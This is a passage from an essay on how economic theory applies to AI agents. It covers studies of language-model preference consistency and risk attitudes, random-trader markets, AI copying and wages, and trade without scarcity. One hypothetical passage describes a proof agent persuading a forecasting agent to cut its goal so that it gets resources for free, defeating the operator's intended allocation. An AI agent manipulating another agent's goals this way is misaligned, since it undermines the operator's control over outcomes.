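This is real inconsistency, but the test is very strict. One changed answer out of 20 moves a rate by five percentage points, which can be enough to fail. A model must also get all six transitions between steps right to pass. If each transition were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, GPT-5.4's 58.6% would mean it got each one right about 91% of the time.

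The test is lenient because a model passes if its rates stay flat. A model that rejects every version of the generator in favour of world peace passes, since its rates are all zero and never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average rates were also notably flat, so some of that score may come from comparisons that hardly tested it. Some of the gain from reasoning may also come from such comparisons. When GPT-5.4 reasoned, its score rose, but the share of comparisons with a statistically reliable trend fell from 77% to 66%.

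Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed an average of 89% of the tests about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. The first category had only four ladders and the second only three, so the exact figures don't mean much.

### Choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models had to reply with a single token, A or B, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

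Single-token answers make a model's preferences unusually easy to measure. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at the standard setting the odds of A against B are e raised to the difference between their scores. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe human choices, treating the scores as utilities with random noise added. They have to estimate people's scores from many choices. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from the seven models with released weights and estimated them for the other five by asking each question repeatedly.

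All twelve models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse in both respects. Eleven of them also avoided cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in at least 95% of the sets of three portfolios where one was possible, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in about 86%.

The order of the options still mattered. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one of the two labels, which is harmless in itself. But Buchanan and Foster also swapped the order of different portfolios and counted how often the seven open models chose the same position both times, and so switched portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio was better on return and the other on risk, and in 42% of comparisons where the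 model valued the two portfolios roughly equally.

Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. A rational agent should ignore it, so the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other should stay the same, but they changed in every model. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.92 means the odds changed by about 17%, and 0.12 means they changed about fifteenfold. The models usually still preferred the same portfolio, but how strongly they preferred it varied.

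### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent and σ is the standard deviation. A higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, and the estimates varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3.

These differences can change decisions. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% with 30%. Qwen's β of 0.0031 gives the safer portfolio a utility of about 5.6 and the riskier one 6.9, so Qwen should choose the riskier one. Ministral's β of 0.0114 gives utilities of about 4.4 and −1.4, so Ministral should choose the safer one. A principal who gave neither model instructions about risk would get a different investment from each.

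A model's attitude to risk is not very stable either, and changing how information is presented can affect it as much as changing the model. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information in a more compact layout, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk.

Reasoning also seems to affect a model's choices. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, let a small Qwen3 model think before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. It nearly always chose the option with the higher expected winnings, so it was close to neutral about risk. But it much preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, although the prompt gave it no reason to think the unknown chance was worse. Prompting the model to act mildly afraid made it refuse every gamble.

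A developer can also choose the attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1 (8B) so that its odds of choosing each portfolio would match those implied by a target β, which was 0.0001 for one version and 0.0045 for another. On portfolios not used in training, they measured β values of 0.00009 and 0.0046. The training also penalised the model for favouring a label, and that bias almost disappeared.

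This supports Parkes and Wellman's idea that designers can build agents closer to *homo economicus*, at least for one kind of decision. The test questions were also about portfolios, so it's unclear whether the new attitude would affect how the model bought insurance or chip-hours. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good goal because, as Andrews stresses, a model can satisfy every axiom while maximising something its principal would hate.

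### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging results across different orderings of the options. Suppose a model chooses between running a job in the morning, afternoon or evening. With the options in one order, it picks morning over afternoon 90% of the time, afternoon over evening 90% of the time, and morning over evening only 40% of the time. With the order reversed, the three figures are 40%, 40% and 90%. The model's majority choices form a cycle in each case, but the averages are all 65%, which gives a consistent ranking of morning, afternoon, evening.

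In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, with reasoning turned off. The violations covered seven moral principles, and each model answered twelve sets of questions. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, though none of these averaged rankings matched a ranking from the individual sets.

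The models' choices were still far from random. They gave a consistent ranking of seven principles in 36 of 60 sets, while deciding each pair by coin toss would do so in about one set in 400. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

The averaging problem also affects the earlier studies. Mazeika and colleagues pooled answers across both orders before looking for cycles, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for order before testing whether rankings were consistent. This is reasonable for finding a model's underlying tendencies, but an agent in a market sees each offer in only one order, so its actual choices may be less consistent than the pooled ones.

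The studies also differ in what they changed. *Utility Engineering* predicted new pairings of outcomes already on its list, while Ajayi and colleagues altered the outcomes themselves. Consistency also varies across tests of models' beliefs, which an agent needs as well as preferences to maximise expected utility. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. But when its estimates should have only risen or only fallen as a quantity in the question increased, they moved the wrong way in 29% of cases. Models seem to apply a clear logical rule more reliably than they keep a series of separate judgements consistent.

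Subject matter probably explains some of the rest. Two numbers describe a portfolio completely, so a model can use a simple formula to rank portfolios consistently. There is no such formula for comparing religious freedom with a cure for a disease, and models learn from texts that contain conflicting views on such comparisons.

The effect of reasoning is mixed. Tak and colleagues tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that those that reasoned complied more often. They called it ungrounded to use models without reasoning in economic settings. Most models in the ladder study also improved with reasoning. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio, the bias towards the first option grew in three of them, and in the fourth it reversed direction and became larger. This may be because a model that has settled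 on the first option can always find reasons to support it.

### Where the rational-agent model fits

The rational-agent model works best when one option is much better than the other by the agent's own goals. For example, the forecasting agent values one night chip-hour as much as three day chip-hours, so it should accept an offer to swap one of its day chip-hours for a night chip-hour, however the offer is presented. Many economic predictions require only this much consistency.

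The rational-agent model is less reliable when the agent is close to indifferent. At a price of 2.9 day chip-hours for a night one, trading is still slightly better for the forecasting agent, but the order in which the options are listed might determine whether it trades. Failing to trade would be a small mistake by the agent's own goals, since it gives up only a tenth of a forecast per chip-hour. But small losses can add up over thousands of trades, especially if the seller knows which position the agent favours. This is similar to a money pump but weaker, and it works even on an agent whose underlying ranking contains no cycles.

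Predictions that depend on the strength of a preference are also unreliable. To predict how much an agent would pay to avoid a power cut, an economist has to know the agent's attitude to risk, which can change with the layout of a prompt. The economist would do better to measure that attitude with the exact prompt and model that the principal plans to use, and to repeat the test if either changes.

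Models' choices from a menu also only partly predict their answers to open-ended questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if the museum has many paintings, so the fitted utilities do help predict how models behave outside the test.

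Newer models may do better. Even Wasson and colleagues, who published in November 2026, tested GPT-5.2 rather than the strongest models available that month. In the meantime, a principal can do as these experiments did and ask the agent to make each important choice twice, with the order of the options swapped. If the two answers differ, the agent probably values the options about equally, so the principal can pick either one without losing much by the agent's ranking.

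## Which economic laws carry over to agents that are not human?

Some economic laws hold even for agents that choose at random, so inconsistent choices by AI agents don't undermine every law. Other laws can fail even when agents are perfectly rational. AI adds new ways for these to fail, because an owner can copy an AI agent, merge it with another or rewrite its goals.

### Demand from random shoppers

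Under the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks usually derive this law by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, but in 1962 the economist Gary Becker derived it from shoppers who choose at random. Suppose an agent has $12 to spend on compute and data storage and divides it at random, with every split equally likely. On average it spends $6 on compute, which buys 6 chip-hours at $1 each or 3 at $2 each.

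Becker gave every possible split the same chance, but Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that the argument holds without this assumption. If an agent with budget I spends an average share a of it on a good with price p, its average purchase is aI/p, which falls as p rises. For example, an agent that favours storage and spends an average of only a quarter of its $12 on compute buys an average of 3 chip-hours at $1 each and 1.5 at $2. Peck also noted that a textbook utility maximiser that always spends fixed shares of its budget has exactly the same demand curve. An economist who saw only average purchases couldn't tell the two apart, but one who saw individual purchases often could, because a random shopper will often contradict itself in the way that GARP rules out. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments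 that used Becker's random shopper as an alternative to the rational one.

The average share has to stay the same when the price changes. If a price rise from $1 to $2 led the agent to spend three quarters of its $12 budget on compute instead of one quarter, it would buy 4.5 chip-hours instead of 3. The budget alone only limits the agent to 12 chip-hours at $1 and 6 at $2. An agent with a satiable goal that needs exactly four chip-hours will buy four at either price, and will cut back only when the price passes $3. So the law of demand depends on some assumption about behaviour, but a weak one that even crude software can meet.

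Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, explains that Becker had a similar argument for sellers. A higher price makes more methods of production profitable, and firms that keep losing money eventually close, so supply rises with the price however managers make their decisions. Shalizi also points out that, awkwardly for economists, if random shoppers produce normal demand curves, then those curves are no evidence that shoppers are getting what is good for them. Likewise, an agent that buys less compute when the price rises is responding to its budget, but it may still be buying the wrong things for its principal.

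The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't really got rid of rationality. Becker's consumers took prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). According to the summary of Kirzner's argument on Econlib, market participants can't all take prices as given, because a market reaches equilibrium only if at least some of them act purposefully. Three decades later, an experiment tested what happens when traders who act at random set the prices themselves.

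### Markets of random traders

The experiment came out of a course on program trading that the economist Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that his students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the good is worth to it. The program has no memory, doesn't learn and doesn't maximise anything. Gode and Sunder called such programs zero-intelligence traders.

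The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the market's gains from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gains. Duffy's *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* reports average efficiencies of 98.7% for the random traders and 97.6% for human traders in the same market. When Gode and Sunder let the programs bid more than a good was worth to them or sell below cost, efficiency fell to 78.3%. Sunder says the two spent months looking for a bug that would explain the high figure, and found many bugs but none that changed the result.

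Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' intelligence. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example that helps explain what the structure does. Buyers value five units of a good at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. The total gain is highest, at $15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller and so on, nobody loses money, but the total gain is only $5.

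Efficiency therefore depends both on traders refusing to trade at a loss and on the auction giving priority to the highest bids and the lowest asking prices. Buyers who value the good more bid higher on average, even when they bid at random, so they tend to trade first.

A simple example shows how much this protection helps. Suppose a chip-hour is worth $10 to one job and $5 to each of a large number of other jobs. If the operator assigns the chip-hour at random, one of the $5 jobs will almost certainly get it, and half the possible value is lost. Now suppose that every job bids a random amount up to its value and the highest bid wins. With so many bidders, the best bid from the $5 jobs will be close to $5. The $10 job bids more than that half the time, so the average value is 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $5 = $7.50, or 75% of the maximum.

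No other value for the crowd gives a worse result. If the chip-hour is worth $2 to each of them, they win 20% of the time. If it is worth $8, they win 80% of the time but waste $2. The average is $8.40 in both cases. Sunder gives the same 75% floor and reports that it rises to 81% in a double auction where sellers also make offers and traders have many chances to bid.

### How much intelligence a market needs

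Critics have found that this result depends on several hidden assumptions. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losing trades as a rule of the market, much like Becker's budget. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that it is a rule of behaviour. Suppose an agent has $100 and a chip-hour is worth $5 to it. The data centre's operator can reject a bid of $101, because the agent couldn't pay. But the operator doesn't know what the chip-hour is worth to the agent, so it has no reason to reject a bid of $6. The agent has to keep its own bids to $5 or less. On this view, Gode and Sunder's random traders already had the part of rationality that mattered most, and the fall to 78.3% is the effect of removing it.

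Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converged. In their simulations of random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. The spread of prices narrows towards the end of each period, but only because the traders with the most to gain have already left, and it widens again when the next period starts. For simulated traders that used past offers to estimate how likely an offer at each price was to be accepted, the median was 1.74.

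The random traders' high efficiency also depended on a rule in the experiment's software. After each trade, the software erased every outstanding offer, which gave each trader many chances to name a new price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and about 50% without it. Erasing only some of the offers was enough to restore high efficiency.

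Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. For example, if every seller has a cost of $2 and there is more than enough supply, the equilibrium price is $2. Random sellers never ask for less than $2 and usually ask for more, so the average price stays above $2. When Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a simple form of learning, prices came much closer to those of human traders.

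*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) may report the most relevant test for AI agents. In Gode and Sunder's market, trades use up the best opportunities, which pushes later prices towards equilibrium. Brewer and colleagues replaced each opportunity as soon as a trader used it. People still found the equilibrium price, but the random programs didn't. A market for compute is probably more like Brewer's than Gode and Sunder's, since new jobs keep arriving. Duffy describes another hard case, in which sellers pay a large cost to enter the market, as a company does when it powers up a data centre. People traded less efficiently than in the standard market, and random programs did significantly worse than people.

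These experiments suggest that in a well-designed auction, agents that refuse losing trades can capture most of the gains from trade, and agents that also remember recent prices can usually find a stable price. Current language models can probably refuse losing trades, since they reliably reject options that are clearly worse. They are inconsistent when options are close, but this should do little harm to a market.

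### Rational agents and unstable prices

Making agents more rational doesn't guarantee an orderly market either. In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a group of utility maximisers can produce almost any pattern of total demand. The pattern must meet a few basic conditions, such as total spending matching total income, but demand for a good need not fall as its price rises. The market may also have several equilibria, and prices may move away from one instead of towards it.

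Suppose a data centre has many agents of two types. Each agent of the first type owns 100 night chip-hours and runs jobs that need three night chip-hours for each day chip-hour. Each agent of the second type owns 100 day chip-hours and runs jobs that need three day chip-hours for each night chip-hour. All the agents have perfectly consistent preferences and want to run as many jobs as possible. If one night chip-hour trades for one day chip-hour, each agent of the first type uses 75 night chip-hours and each agent of the second type uses 25, so a pair with one agent of each type uses exactly the 100 it owns.

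Now suppose the price of a night chip-hour doubles. The owners of night chip-hours are richer, so they run more jobs and use 85.7 night chip-hours each. The other agents cut back to 20. Total demand rises to 105.7 despite the higher price, while supply is still 100. The shortage pushes the price up further, away from the equilibrium.

Random agents with the same endowments would keep the price more stable. If each spends half its wealth on night chip-hours on average, total demand is 100 at a price of one but 75 at a price of two, so the surplus pushes the price back down. Tubaro combines the two results to suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly markets.

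The example depends on agents that own large amounts of the good they mostly use themselves. This could describe AI companies that run their own models in their own data centres. Compute markets won't necessarily be unstable, but economists can't rule out instability just because the traders are rational.

### The dispute over sealed minds

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the economist Robin Hanson was analysing AI with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", but cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky thought the important consequences would appear when someone changed the designs of the minds inside the boxes.

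Hanson replied the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008). He found the complaint odd, because critics usually say that economists' models contain too little humanity. By default, economists assume that people live forever, know everything, make no mental mistakes and keep every deal, just as physicists begin with frictionless surfaces. Hanson wrote that, to a first approximation, economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. Every model leaves things out, so a critic has to identify an omission that leads to a wrong answer.

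They also disagreed about selfishness. Yudkowsky argued that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would collapse or at least need vastly more policing. Hanson thought economists understood well enough how selfish creatures can cooperate. He thought such creatures might need somewhat more policing, but a global economy could survive. Hanson seems right about agents that the police can catch and punish, but an agent strong enough to ignore the police may have little reason to respect property.

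Hanson's reply is convincing for laws that depend only on a budget and a ranking of outcomes. The shortage that follows a price ceiling, for example, doesn't depend on how the buyers work internally. Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger when a prediction depends on a fact about people that economists rarely need to mention, such as the roughly twenty years it takes to raise a new worker. Hanson himself listed several ways AIs might differ from people, including the ability to copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds and let others inspect their thoughts.

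### What copying does to wages

Suppose universities pay people $40 an hour to check proofs. An AI model becomes equally good at the job, and one copy costs $2 an hour to run, including electricity and chip rental. The first company to offer the service might charge $39 and make $37 an hour on each copy. A rival with an equally good model can charge $30 and still make $28. As long as the price is above $2, any company can profit by running another copy and charging a little less than the others, so the price falls towards $2. Human checkers have to accept about the same pay or find other work.

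Competition pushes a price towards the cost of supplying more, and this ordinary law applies to AI workers as well as human ones. But the supply of AI workers can grow unusually quickly and cheaply, because a new copy of a model has the skills from the start. High pay also attracts newcomers to human professions, but they take years to train, and few will work for less than they could earn elsewhere.

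Most of the gain goes to whoever owns what others can't copy. If only one company has a good enough model and keeps its weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) secret, it can go on charging $39. The weights are physically easy to copy, but secrecy and the law prevent others from doing so.

The supply of chips can also be the limit. Suppose several companies have the model, but there are only 1,000 chips, each able to run one copy, and universities want many more than 1,000 copies at $40 an hour. The companies then compete for chips, and the rent on each chip rises from $1 to about $39. The price of checking stays at $40, but almost all of it goes to the owners of the chips. The price therefore falls to $2 only if the supply of chips can grow along with the number of copies.

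If manufacturers do make enough chips, the price falls and the universities gain. They may then want so many more proofs that something else runs short, such as the time of the mathematician who settles difficult steps, and she can charge more per hour. Copying a skill makes it cheap, but can raise the price of anything people need to use with it.

The argument also holds only if sellers respond to each other's prices. If sellers set prices at random, prices would stay above $2, as in the asymmetric markets that Cliff and Bruten studied, because nothing would lead sellers to undercut a rival.

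Laws about averages are harder to apply to copies of one model. Becker's argument works for a crowd of random shoppers because their errors largely cancel out. If a model favours the first option on a list, a thousand copies of it will share that bias, so their errors will add up. Copies may also recognise each other's strategies, which could undermine auctions that assume independent bidders.

### Labour, capital and growth

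Some AI researchers argue that economists are wrong to divide the inputs to production into labour, meaning human work, and capital, meaning equipment such as machines and buildings. An AI system that could found companies, do research and learn new jobs by itself would run on chips and electricity but have much in common with a worker.

According to these critics, such a system would combine two patterns that economists usually study separately. Population growth needn't lower wages in the long run, because the added people also start businesses and buy goods. Products usually become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them and gain experience. If AI workers keep finding valuable things to do while the cost of making them falls, the profits from each generation of AI workers would pay for a larger one, and the market may never settle at a lasting price.

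The wage example suggests how fast growth could be. If a copy brings in $40 an hour and uses $1 of electricity, its owner keeps $39, enough to buy a $39,000 chip after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The owner could then run twice as many copies. This could continue only while customers kept paying $40 and factories could supply the chips. The two arguments are compatible because competition drives pay towards the cost of a copy when there are more copies than useful work for them to do, while the growth argument depends on new work continuing to appear and the cost of a copy continuing to fall.

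Economists reply that supply can equal demand at each moment even if the price changes the next day, and that they have long studied economies that grow without settling at a fixed size. They add that electricity, chips and the materials for them could become more expensive as production expands, which would slow the loop. The critics answer that AI workers would redesign products to avoid whatever was in short supply. How quickly they could do so depends on engineering and can't be derived from economic theory.

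Another reply is that the existing concept of human capital, the skills people build up through education and experience, may suit AI better than the older categories of labour and capital. One alternative is to divide inputs into physical work and information processing, whether a person or a machine does them. Most of the theory can stay after such a change. Classifying AI as capital would be a mistake if it led economists to assume that AI, like an injection-moulding machine, can't start a business or order more machines.

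### Speed, mergers and readable minds

An agent that can run at different speeds does different amounts of work in an hour. Suppose an agent that writes proofs runs ten times as fast on ten times as many chips, for $20 an hour instead of $2. Each proof costs the same as before, but an urgent one is ready in six minutes instead of an hour. The hourly wage is then a poor measure of what the agent offers, and customers would compare the price per proof and the price of a quick answer. Ordinary economic theory can treat fast and slow work as two different goods. Deadlines and appeals designed for people are harder to adapt, because a fast agent could complete thousands of trades before a human official reads the first complaint.

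If the forecasting agent and the proof agent in the data centre merged, they would no longer exchange chip-hours, so there would be no price and no risk that one would fail to deliver. But the merged agent would have to decide how many proofs a forecast is worth, which neither agent had to do before.

Some deals could be easier if agents can inspect each other's goals and plans. Before the forecasting agent hands over any day chip-hours, the proof agent could use such an inspection to prove that it intends to deliver its night ones. Hanson suggested that AIs might do this to show commitment or honesty. But he added that an agent's current beliefs might be sincere even though an earlier process had distorted them to suit its interests, so others might also need a record of how it came to hold them.

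Openness could also hurt an agent in a negotiation. The forecasting agent would give up to three day chip-hours for one night chip-hour. A seller that could read this in the agent's code might ask for 2.9 and refuse to accept less, whereas a seller that had to guess might settle for less. Agents would therefore benefit from a way to show that they intend to deliver while hiding the most they would give up.

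### When someone can edit an agent's goals

Editable goals create a problem for the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a central result about fairness. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Usually many allocations are efficient, and some are much more equal than others. Under the theorem, a government can reach the one it wants by redistributing endowments and leaving the rest to competitive trade. This works if preferences and production methods meet certain conditions, mainly convexity. Roughly, convexity means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

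Suppose the data centre's operator wants the forecasting agent to make 180 forecasts and the proof agent to check 240 proofs. The operator can achieve this by choosing only the agents' endowments and letting them trade. It gives the forecasting agent 30 day chip-hours and the proof agent the remaining 70, plus all 100 night chip-hours. At a price of half a day chip-hour per night chip-hour, the forecasting agent buys 60 night chip-hours, enough for its 180 forecasts. The proof agent ends up with 100 day and 40 night chip-hours, enough for 240 proofs.

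Now suppose that after the operator has handed out the chip-hours, the proof agent persuades the forecasting agent that 90 forecasts are enough. The forecasting agent trades 15 day chip-hours for only 30 night ones. It has no use for its other 15 day chip-hours, so the proof agent can have them for nothing and check 270 proofs. The forecasting agent has fully met its new goal, but by its old goal it has lost half its forecasts. The operator has missed the target even though both agents traded voluntarily and got what they wanted.

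*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists seven conditions that the standard proof of the theorem needs in an economy with very capable AI. One rules out this kind of manipulation between the transfer and the trade, unless the price or the rules account for it. Another requires rules for agents that modify, copy, merge or split themselves, because otherwise the group whose welfare the theorem concerns may change before the trade. The proof also needs a settled answer to whose welfare counts, which is difficult when people disagree about whether AI systems have welfare at all.

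If an agent's preferences depend on context in a way that no single ranking can explain, someone also has to decide which ranking counts, and that decision has to hold throughout the trade. This could matter for current models, whose rankings can change with the order in which options are presented. If an operator measures an agent's preferences with one prompt and the market uses another, the endowments may suit preferences that the agent doesn't act on.

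The remaining conditions are that suitable prices exist, that the rules protect any rights that goods can't compensate for, and that the institution in charge can check the result. Perrier proves that the standard argument needs all seven conditions, but leaves open whether another argument could reach the same conclusion without them. The proof also doesn't establish that real AI economies will violate these conditions.

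Advertisers and politicians already try to change what people want, but economists can often ignore this because people's goals tend to change slowly compared with the time a trade takes. A developer could change an AI agent's goal in seconds, but an operator might also be able to lock every agent's goals until trading ends, which nobody can do with human traders.

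## Does trade require scarcity?

Trade requires each party to want something that the other can supply or do, so it would stop if every agent already had all it wanted. But it doesn't require a shortage of physical resources. Two agents may trade even when there is enough for both, if each holds resources the other wants. Agents with more material goods than they can use may still exchange promises to stop doing things that bother each other.

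### Unmet wants on both sides

Consider two AI agents, A and B, whose tasks each use one unit of compute and one unit of energy. An agent with c units of compute and e units of energy finishes min(c, e) tasks, the smaller of the two numbers. A holds 8 compute and 2 energy, and B holds 2 compute and 8 energy. Alone, each finishes 2 tasks and has 6 units it can't use. If A gives B 3 units of compute for 3 units of energy, both hold 5 of each and finish 5 tasks. (If A instead gave 4 units of compute for 2 of energy, A would finish 4 tasks and B would finish 6, so they would have to bargain over the terms.)

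If each agent wants to complete only 2 tasks, they don't trade. A has no use for more energy, so B has nothing to offer it. If A wants to complete only 2 tasks but B wants to complete as many as possible, A could give B its 6 spare units of compute, but that would be a gift, because B still has nothing A wants.

Now suppose each agent wants to run 4 tasks. Together they need 8 units of compute and 8 of energy, and they have 10 of each, so there is enough for every task. But A still has only 2 units of energy. It swaps 2 units of compute for 2 of energy, and both agents then finish their 4 tasks. The trade has no opportunity cost, because neither agent had any other use for what it gave up.

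Trade therefore requires each agent to lack something it wants, but the group as a whole can have plenty. So AI wouldn't end trade just by producing enough for everyone. Somebody would also have to get the goods to the agents that want them, though a planner or a generous owner could do this as well as a market.

### Differences between agents

Scarcity isn't enough for trade either. If each task uses one unit of compute and one of energy, and A and B each hold 5 of both, they can complete 5 tasks each. Both want to complete more and are short of resources, but swapping a unit of compute for a unit of energy would leave each with only 4 tasks. The agents must also differ in some way that makes a swap worthwhile.

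Two agents with the same resources can gain from trade if their goals differ. Suppose agents A and B each have 6 units of compute and 6 of energy. Each of A's tasks uses 2 units of compute and 1 of energy, while each of B's uses 1 of compute and 2 of energy. Alone, each agent finishes 3 tasks. If A trades 2 units of energy for 2 of B's compute, each finishes 4.

*The Point of Trade*, a dialogue about why modern societies are so much richer than hunter-gatherers, removes the reasons for trade one at a time by supposing that people have identical tastes and inborn talents, switch tasks with no loss of productivity, travel by teleporter and download each other's skills for free. The dialogue concludes that trade would then be pointless, but according to a note added later, two reasons remain, which readers were left to work out. They suggested unequal holdings and economies of scale, among others.

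Copies of one AI model come close to these imaginary people, since they have the same talents and a developer can give them all the same skills. Unequal holdings could still give them a reason to trade, as in the original example, where A and B have the same abilities and the same kind of goal and differ only in what they own.

The dialogue also gives little weight to swaps of existing goods, because they only move a fixed stock around. That is a fair point about apples and oranges, but such a swap raises A and B's combined output from 4 tasks to 10, because compute is useless without energy. This case doesn't arise in the dialogue, which assumes that anyone can produce a missing input, such as iron, with the same effort, whereas A can't produce energy at all.

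Economies of scale can give even identical agents a reason to trade. Suppose A and B are equally good at everything, each has 10 units of compute and plenty of energy, and each wants equal numbers of storm forecasts and checked proofs. Every forecast or proof takes one unit of compute, but loading the software for each kind of work takes two. An agent that does both spends 4 units on loading and produces 3 forecasts and 3 proofs. If A makes only forecasts and B checks only proofs, they produce 8 forecasts and 8 proofs, and swapping half their output leaves each with 4 forecasts and 4 proofs.

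### Comparative advantage and limited capacity

A strong agent can gain by trading with a weak one if the weak one has a comparative advantage, meaning it can make something at a lower opportunity cost. Suppose A can write 10 programs or check 10 proofs in an hour, while B can write 1 program or check 4 proofs. A is faster at both, but A gives up one program for each proof it checks, while B gives up only a quarter of a program. B can spend an hour checking 4 proofs and swap them for 2 programs, twice as many as it could have written itself in that time. A spends 12 minutes writing the programs and saves the 24 minutes it would have spent on the proofs.

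A gains from the trade because it has other uses for the time it saves. If A could run unlimited copies of itself at no cost, it could check proofs without writing fewer programs. Its opportunity cost would be zero for everything, so it would have no reason to pay B.

Benford and Benford made a similar point in an essay about aliens with robot workers. If the number of robots is finite, their owners have to choose which tasks to give them, so the robots' labour has value. They added that even self-replicating robots use materials and energy.

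AI agents will probably be cheap to copy but not free. If running A for an hour costs $1, B's 4 proofs save A 40 cents, so A will pay at most 40 cents for B's hour of work. If A's cost falls to one cent an hour, it will pay at most 0.4 cents. B has the same comparative advantage in both cases, but its pay may no longer cover its electricity. Similarly, a human proof checker's pay may no longer cover food. Comparative advantage means that some mutually beneficial trade exists when capacity is limited, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on.

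### Free goods

Economists call a good free if supply at least meets demand at a price of zero. A free good can still be essential. Suppose a market has equal numbers of two types of agent, all trying to finish as many tasks as possible, and each task takes one unit of compute and one of energy. Each A-type agent holds 10 compute and 2 energy, and each B-type agent holds 2 compute and 6 energy. Each pair of A and B agents therefore has 12 units of compute but only 8 of energy, so at most 8 tasks get done per pair and 4 units of compute go unused. The A-type agents undercut each other to sell their spare compute until its price reaches zero.

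At a price of zero, each B-type agent takes the compute it needs and finishes 6 tasks. The A-type agents have nothing of value to offer for energy, so they finish 2 tasks each, as they would have without a market. Every task still requires a unit of compute, but the price is zero because an extra unit wouldn't let anyone finish another task.

Suppose a new power station gives each B-type agent another 6 units of energy. Each pair then has 14 units of energy but still 12 of compute, so energy is free and compute is scarce. The A-type agents finish 10 tasks each, and the B-type agents finish only 2, although they own twice as much energy as before. Making one input abundant can therefore make another scarce, and the owners of the newly abundant input may end up worse off.

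### Information and exclusion

Information can also be free in the sense that its owner keeps it after giving somebody else a copy. In the original example, A and B each hold 5 compute and 5 energy after their swap. If A has written a program that halves the compute and energy each task needs, a copy would let B finish 10 tasks instead of 5, and A would still have the program.

A might not share it, though. As one reader of *The Point of Trade* noted, people who can share their expertise for free won't necessarily do so. Like a company with secret model weights, A can charge for the program as long as nobody else can copy it. The program is then scarce for B, but only because A withholds it.

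Exclusion can be wasteful. Suppose A charges 2 units of compute and 2 of energy for its program. B accepts and uses its remaining 3 units of each to finish 6 tasks, one more than before. A third agent, C, has only one unit of each, which is too little to buy the program. With the program, C would finish 2 tasks instead of 1, so the fee prevents a task that would have used no more of anyone's resources. But if A couldn't charge, it might not have used compute to write the program. Another reader gave the example of a video game that took centuries of combined labour to make but takes very little to copy.

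Existing information is abundant because it is easy to copy, but finding new information still takes resources. An AI agent with a copy of every published proof has to use compute to find a new one.

### Rank, originals and delay

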